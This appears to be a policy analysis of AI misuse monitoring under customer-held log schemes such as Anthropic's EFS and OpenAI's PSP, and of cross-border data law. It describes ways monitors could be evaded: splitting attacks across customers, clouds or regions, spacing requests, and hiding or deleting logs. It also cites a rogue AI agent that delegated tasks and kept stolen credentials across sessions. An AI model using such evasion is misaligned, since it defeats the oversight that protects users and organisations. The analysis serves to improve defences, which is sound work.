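Under EFS, the customer keeps its prompts and answers in its own Amazon or Google storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or work on cyber or biological weapons. As an example of what Anthropic wants to catch, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

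When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it produces a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the report from the customer's storage or through an API, and can feed it into its existing security alert software. The team can then look up the conversations. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy of the data once they have moved it to the customer's storage, which implies that they hold it briefly first.

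Who runs the analysis depends on where the customer buys Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. On Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic presumably operates the safeguards. EFS is not yet available to Microsoft's customers.

In September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a company could use its own storage and still let Anthropic's reviewers open flagged conversations. According to Pogorelec, the November beta allows no review by Anthropic's or the cloud company's staff, so Anthropic may have changed the terms. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

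Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that this makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. The window also cannot be longer than the customer keeps its data, so a bank that deleted its logs after a week would leave the monitor only a week to search. The plan that Reuters described in August kept the 30-day minimum, but The Stack reported in September that customers could store the data under their own retention policies.

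| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google |
| What it includes | All prompts and answers | Referred and sampled exchanges | Flagged and sampled exchanges | Prompts and answers |
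| Customer's own keys | Optional for eligible customers | Optional | Not mentioned in the terms | Optional |
| Who runs the analysis | Automated systems of Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their own services |
| What the developer learns | The flag, and the content if a reviewer opens it | Category and severity | Category and severity | Not stated |
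| Who reviews a flag | A few approved reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, from their own records | Customer's staff |
| How to contest a flag | No special procedure announced | Customer may share content | Customer may share content | Customer clears false alarms itself |

In August the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the dispute as being over who holds the evidence. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS may go further than OpenAI did, because Anthropic's announcement describes flags going straight to the customer and mentions no copy for Anthropic. Anthropic probably still learns something from its other checks, since under an ordinary ZDR agreement it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even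 though it discards the text.

### Software that reads what staff cannot

A program normally has to decrypt encrypted conversations before it can search them for patterns. The customer therefore has to trust the provider's software to release only the alert. A customer that manages its own storage and keys can log each time the program opens a record, but the log does not show what the program did with the text.

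Trusted hardware could prove which program had run. Tetali's team at OpenAI works on such designs, but neither company said in its announcement that its scheme uses them. Gogia considers PSP entirely feasible because security companies have long worked from derived signals, but expects verification to be the hard part. For now, customers have to rely largely on the contract and any audits they can negotiate.

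### Attacks through several customers

Both schemes should be able to link accounts within one company, and a large bank may have thousands of them. Neither announcement says that the software can compare the contents of different customers' logs.

A thief who has stolen credentials from a bank, a law firm and a retailer could do a third of the work through each, leaving a third of the evidence in each customer's logs. If each third is suspicious enough to cause an alert, OpenAI would receive three alerts of the same category, perhaps within an hour, and could check whether the requests came from the same IP address. But if no third is suspicious enough by itself, OpenAI would have no alerts to compare, which is the same weakness that comes from splitting logs by region.

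Logs can also be split between clouds. If a company uses Claude through both Amazon and Google, each cloud company runs its own monitor and doesn't see the other's logs. The customer's security team receives alerts from both, so it is best placed to connect them. The team could also combine alerts from Frankfurt and Tokyo more easily than the underlying conversations, because a Safety Case contains no prompts. However, a Safety Case that identified an employee might still be personal data.

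### When the customer is the attacker

Leaving the logs with customers relies on them wanting to find misuse. A bank would want to know if a thief were using its account, but a company running the attack itself would learn from the alert that it had been detected and could change its methods.

The operators of the life sciences platform that Anthropic investigated in May 2026 used a ZDR service to hide what their scientists were asking. If that service had used EFS and passed the flags on to its business customers, the flags would have gone to the people Anthropic was investigating. This risk is realistic because Anthropic lets some products built on Claude extend ZDR to their own customers and is working to bring such products into EFS.

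OpenAI has some protection against this because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can decide whether to act, but it can't see the content. Suppose 10,000 organisations use PSP and 10 of them are attackers. If the monitor flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 9 attackers and about 100 innocent customers. Human reviewers would normally separate the two groups by reading the conversations, but OpenAI has to ask the customers for those conversations, and an attacker would send only harmless ones. The index of stored records might help OpenAI notice that some records were missing.

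If OpenAI distrusts a customer, it can impose Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content from later requests but would not recover earlier ones. Anthropic's terms for temporary ZDR on Fable similarly keep its real-time classifiers and enforcement in place, and let it withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

A dishonest customer could also delete its logs. OpenAI's guide forbids early deletion, and OpenAI could presumably detect it when a reference in its index pointed to a missing log. That would be grounds for suspicion, but the evidence in the log would be gone.

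Neglect is probably a more common danger than dishonesty. Neither company's announcement sets a deadline for answering an alert or a penalty for ignoring one. The banks that helped design EFS have large security departments, but a small firm might leave a Safety Case unread for weeks. OpenAI at least knows that a severe alert exists and can follow up.

### Malfunctions and missing results

When a model malfunctions, customer-held logs are better than ordinary ZDR because a record may survive. If the pharmacy chain in Lyon had used EFS, the conversation in which the assistant ignored a cancelled order could still have been in the chain's storage when the patient fell ill. Under PSP, it would have been there only if a classifier had referred it or the sample had included it.

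The chain would still have to share the conversation before the developer could find the fault. Other customers may also benefit less from each discovery. Anthropic does not use EFS data to train its models or classifiers, so discovering a new attack on one bank would not by itself improve the protection of another.

Neither company appears to have published detection results, such as how many attacks its scheme has caught, how many false alarms it has raised, or how it compares with having the developer keep the logs. The companies quoted in Anthropic's September announcement praise the control they will have over their data. They spoke before the rollout, so their praise is evidence that customers wanted the design, but not that it catches attackers.

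### Customer custody and regional storage

Customer custody determines who controls the logs, not which country they are stored in. A German bank could hold its own logs under its own keys in Virginia. A Japanese insurer could keep its logs in Tokyo while OpenAI runs the model elsewhere. OpenAI treats data residency as a separate setting, so a customer that wants both custody and regional storage has to arrange each one.

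Automated analysis can be a cross-border transfer even if no employee reads the data, because the EU test covers making data available to an organisation abroad. If Anthropic's software in the United States read a German bank's logs in Frankfurt, the bank would need the Data Privacy Framework or another legal basis for the transfer, though the lack of human readers may help it argue that the risk is low. If a cloud company's European subsidiary ran the same software in Frankfurt, and nobody outside Europe had access, there would be no transfer.

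This adds little to many customers' obligations, because their prompts already went abroad when the model ran. The question matters more to a company that pays OpenAI for European processing. OpenAI's terms commit it to running the model in the region but do not specify where PSP analyses the records. Neither company's announcement discusses transfer law.

It is also unclear whether a developer has enough control over logs held by a customer for a US court to order the developer to hand them over. OpenAI could argue that the customer has custody and, if the customer has added its own key, that OpenAI cannot decrypt the records alone. A court might respond that OpenAI has some control over records its software routinely opens. No court appears to have decided this question.

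Neither scheme covers consumer accounts. Axios reports that PSP is for eligible business and API customers and leaves the settings for ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans unchanged. So the woman in Leipzig would get no extra protection for her doctor's letter.

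## Should data rules make room for safety monitoring?

Governments disagree about whether people's data should leave the country, but they rarely argue about safety monitoring. American officials mostly want open markets for their companies, and European officials mostly fear demands for data from American courts and intelligence agencies. The rules they adopt also determine whether a safety team can read a log from another country.

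### The US campaign against localization

On 18 February 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable telling American diplomats to lobby against data localization laws. According to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*, he argued that these laws make services more expensive and less secure, hold back AI, and give governments powers that can "undermine civil liberties and enable censorship". He called the GDPR's transfer rules unnecessarily burdensome. The Jerusalem Post reports that the State Department declined to comment on the cable but said the department supports data flows that protect privacy, safety and free expression.

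The security argument is the most relevant to AI monitoring. Attackers can spread an attack over several countries, and defenders who cannot combine records from those countries may miss it. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo make this case in the most detail in their study of security controls. Rubio's point about government control is also somewhat persuasive. If a company must keep a log in Vietnam for two years, the Vietnamese police can demand it, and a dissident there may fear the police more than a safety team in California.

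The best reply is that contracts, not localization laws, keep most logs from American developers. Repealing every such law would not give OpenAI any stored prompts from a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). A company can also keep European logs in Europe and have people there review them, as Microsoft does.

Critics doubt Washington's motives too. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of the board that regulates the Dutch intelligence services, told Reuters that the administration was demanding that Europeans "disregard their own data privacy regulations" for the sake of American business. On 23 November Rubio sent another cable, which defended the CLOUD Act and told diplomats to raise the matter by 19 December. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) quotes him warning of rules that "block US companies from significant and growing market opportunities".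 A commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence of the security benefits, though it doesn't make the security argument wrong.

Enriquez and Chen (2026) argue in *The Logic of Access in US Digital Policy and Diplomacy* that Washington has a double standard because it wants to control American technology companies at home while "unshackling them abroad". They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and trade deals that call on Cambodia, Malaysia and Indonesia not to discriminate against American digital services.

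### European objections to foreign access

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and political opinions, and operators monitoring for abuse search those messages for anything suspicious. A system that can find requests about biological weapons could also find people planning a protest if its operator changed the instructions. When the operator is foreign, the people it monitors cannot vote out the government that can give it orders, and they may struggle to challenge that government in court.

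The privacy group noyb objects mainly to American intelligence agencies, not to safety teams, but the two are hard to separate because an agency can demand logs a safety team has kept. European regulators have acted on similar worries about China in their decisions on TikTok and DeepSeek.

France's certification scheme for cloud services, SecNumCloud, requires legal and technical protection against demands from outside the EU. The qualification lasts three years, with annual audits, according to EconoTimes (2026). Al Bayan's *بياناتك ليست بعيدة عن يد واشنطن.. حتى لو مخزنة خارج أمريكا* (2026) reports that a French official told Reuters the aim is to prevent anyone from seizing European cloud data outside a European legal framework. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with sovereignty criteria for the whole EU. The member states hope it will be adopted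 in late 2027.

Rubio gave the official American answer in his November cable. He argued that US law provides for Justice Department oversight and judicial review, that many other countries have similar powers over data abroad, and that nobody should equate the CLOUD Act with Chinese law. The point about other countries is well supported. A Canadian judge ordered the French company OVHcloud to hand over data stored in Europe. Britain reportedly ordered Apple to change its encryption so that the company could keep answering demands for data, and according to Lawfare, Apple could not even tell the US government about the order. Judicial review is less reassuring for Germans, because Germany has no CLOUD Act agreement, so the act's own ground for challenging an order does not apply.

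Another reply, which does not depend on American law, is that if monitoring is surveillance, it is still surveillance when a reviewer in Frankfurt does it. Keeping the logs in Germany changes who reads them and which courts can intervene. Those changes matter a good deal, but only less monitoring, or methods that hide the content, would reduce how much is read.

### Countries that want their own AI

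Some governments want to build their own AI so that they depend less on foreign developers. If Chile ran its own model on its own computers, no foreign company would need to see the prompts, and Chileans would do the monitoring.

Helberg (2026), the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that this wastes money. He imagines forty governments each building the same thing for markets too small to support it, while American companies move on to the next invention. He points out that the United States had no national champion in 5G equipment, so its companies bought from trusted allies. But the United States also barred new equipment from Huawei because it feared what the Chinese government might do with it, and Europeans now apply much the same reasoning to American cloud services.

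Helberg's timing was also poor. Eleven days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had suspended both worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. In a July cable, Rubio called such claims exaggerated and wrote that the government had no "magic button". That is hard to accept so soon after an order cut off customers around the world, even if only for a few weeks.

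Helberg's argument about cost is stronger. Fifteen Latin American countries contributed to Latam-GPT, an open-source language model developed by a Chilean research centre. Calixto, in *AI governance rules are being written without you*, regards it as a real attempt at independence and calls the American pressure "digital protectionism in reverse". But until a planned regional supercomputer is ready, the model runs on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon could in principle receive an American order to hand over any prompts it stores. Microsoft recommends a cheaper kind of sovereignty. Chang (2026), in *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data*, reports that the company wants the term to mean AI that reflects local languages, culture and values, not isolated national systems. Such AI would serve Chileans better, but it would not change who can read their prompts.

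### Attaching conditions to transfers

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum, founded in 2022 by the United States, Japan, Canada and others, certifies companies instead of restricting where data can go. An approved body checks a company against 50 requirements, and governments can then accept the certificate as a legal basis for sending data to that company. Japan, Singapore, Bermuda and Dubai's financial centre do so, according to the Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026). From April 2027 there will be 57 requirements, and the changes include procedures for assessing risks and notifying people of breaches.

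The Forum's approach suits monitoring because a certified developer could gather logs from every participating country in one place. But the Forum is still small. It began its certification scheme in June 2025 with about 100 companies and grew by 30% in nine months. In a February cable, Rubio told diplomats to promote the Forum, which may make other governments suspicious of it.

The main objection is that a certificate binds a company but not its government, the same weakness the EU Court of Justice found in standard contractual clauses. The EU does not belong to the Forum. When it recognised Japan's data protection law in 2019, it did not let Japanese companies rely on a certificate from the Forum's predecessor to send European data on to other countries.

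The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large industrial democracies, is working on the missing part under the slogan "Data Free Flow with Trust". In June 2026 its data protection and privacy authorities agreed to keep discussing government access to data and ways to make their transfer tools compatible (*Communiqué*, 2026). TECH7, a group of technology trade associations, welcomed the G7's renewed commitment to trusted flows, which is vague enough for nearly everyone to support. The digital ministers' declaration (G7, 2026) supports trusted data flows but preserves governments' ability to pursue "legitimate public policy objectives", which a government could cite to defend a localization law. The privacy authorities will next meet in 2027, when the United States holds the G7 presidency.

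### Four ways to allow monitoring

Lawmakers could allow for safety monitoring without settling the larger dispute. The four options below differ mainly in what leaves the country. None would help monitor someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

| Option | What leaves the country | Who could abuse it | Technical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for security data | Prompts and account data needed for an investigation | Developers, and governments that can demand the exported logs | Trusted hardware with remote attestation |
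| Mutual recognition of local monitors | Certificates and test results | Governments with operations to hide, and companies looking for a lenient monitor | Planted test attacks, and attestation |
| Duty to share signals | Identifiers, counts and descriptions of attacks | Anyone able to put an innocent person on a list | Private set intersection and secure aggregation |
| Mandatory local monitoring | Nothing, unless combined with another option | The host government | Local classifiers and logs, and federated analytics |

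The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies* warns that these technologies "are not silver bullets", because it is hard to combine privacy with useful results and efficient computing.

### An exception for security data

Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises that a company has a legitimate interest in processing personal data when strictly necessary for network and information security. Lawmakers could base an exception for AI monitoring on the same idea, but they would have to extend it in two ways.

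The recital covers the reason for processing data but doesn't give permission to send them abroad. The GDPR allows transfers that serve a "compelling" legitimate interest, but only if they are not repetitive and affect a limited number of people. That might cover one investigation into a ring of 29 accounts, but not continuous monitoring. The recital is also limited to network security, which means protecting computer systems. That includes dealing with stolen credentials, but a user who asks for help with a dangerous biological virus is not attacking a network, and neither is an assistant that orders medicine after the patient has cancelled.

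A wider exception is easier to abuse. A developer might call ordinary usage data "security data" and use them to improve its products. Even an honest developer that handled 100 million European prompts a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them would send a million harmless prompts abroad daily. If the exception covered only flagged prompts, monitors would also miss a harmful project that someone had split into harmless-looking pieces.

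Trusted hardware could enforce the limit on what the data may be used for by letting only an approved detection program run, but it would not stop an operator willing to open the machine. An EU exception would also have to respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the Court of Justice relied when it struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. Lawmakers therefore could not set aside the court's concern about American surveillance simply by exempting security data.

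### Recognising each other's monitors

Under mutual recognition, a German body would oversee monitoring in Germany and a Japanese body in Japan, and each country would accept the other's findings without asking for the logs. The CBPR Forum already works roughly like this for privacy. CLOUD Act agreements are another partial model, because the U.S. Department of Justice limits them to partners with robust protections for privacy and civil liberties.

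Each country would need a way to check that the other's monitor works. It could plant test attacks and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 80 of 100, its true catch rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%. That is precise enough to identify a bad monitor, but not to rank two good ones. Attestation could then show that the tested program was the one running on real traffic. The G7's digital ministers also plan talks on making AI risk assessments comparable, which would help countries agree on what to test.

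A government could abuse the scheme by certifying a monitor that overlooks its own operations. Planted attacks would not reveal this if the monitor ignored only certain accounts. Companies might also route their traffic through whichever country had the least strict monitor. Mutual recognition therefore seems realistic among allies but would do little between the United States and China. It also does not link accounts across borders, so two excellent monitors could each miss half of the same campaign.

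### Sharing signals without content

A duty to share signals would address that gap. A description of a new jailbreak need not contain anyone's data, so transfer law barely restricts sharing it, and a duty would mainly overcome companies' reluctance to help competitors. Card numbers and IP addresses are harder to share because they are usually personal data. A duty under EU law would give companies a legal basis for processing that data, which a voluntary scheme would not itself provide, but companies would still need a lawful way to send the data abroad.

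Companies have started to cooperate voluntarily. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI signed an accord against online scams at a 2026 summit and pledged to share more information with law enforcement, according to Digital Watch.

Private set intersection and secure aggregation could keep the rest of the data hidden, but neither checks whether an entry is true. A government could add a journalist's email address and wait for the match, or a company could list a competitor's customers.

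Honest mistakes would spread as well. If five providers each wrongly banned one customer in 1,000, independently of one another, and each automatically copied the others' bans, about one customer in 200 would lose access to all five. A sensible law would let companies investigate a customer because of a match but not ban them on that basis alone, and would give the customer a way to appeal. Bans would take somewhat longer, because each company would have to find its own evidence first.

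### Requiring local monitoring

A country could instead require every large AI provider to keep logs, tools and trained reviewers on its territory, so that it would no longer depend on a foreign company's willingness to investigate. Microsoft already does something similar in Europe by choice.

The host government is the obvious potential abuser. It could order local staff to search the logs for its critics, and those staff would find it harder to refuse than a team abroad would. Rubio's warning about censorship applies most to this option. The British order to Apple suggests that the risk extends beyond authoritarian states. Customer-held keys could prevent the provider's staff from reading the archive, but a government could then demand access from the customer.

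Requiring local reviewers would hurt small countries most. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about five people, each working 35 hours a week. A provider might accept that expense in Germany but withdraw from a country of five million people, or open a token office there that satisfies the law but catches very little.

Local classifiers can already check single requests, but detecting a campaign spread thinly across several countries would still require federated analytics or shared identifiers. If a country required local monitoring but barred monitors from sending even identifiers or analytics results abroad, it would be better protected against domestic fraudsters than against foreign ones.
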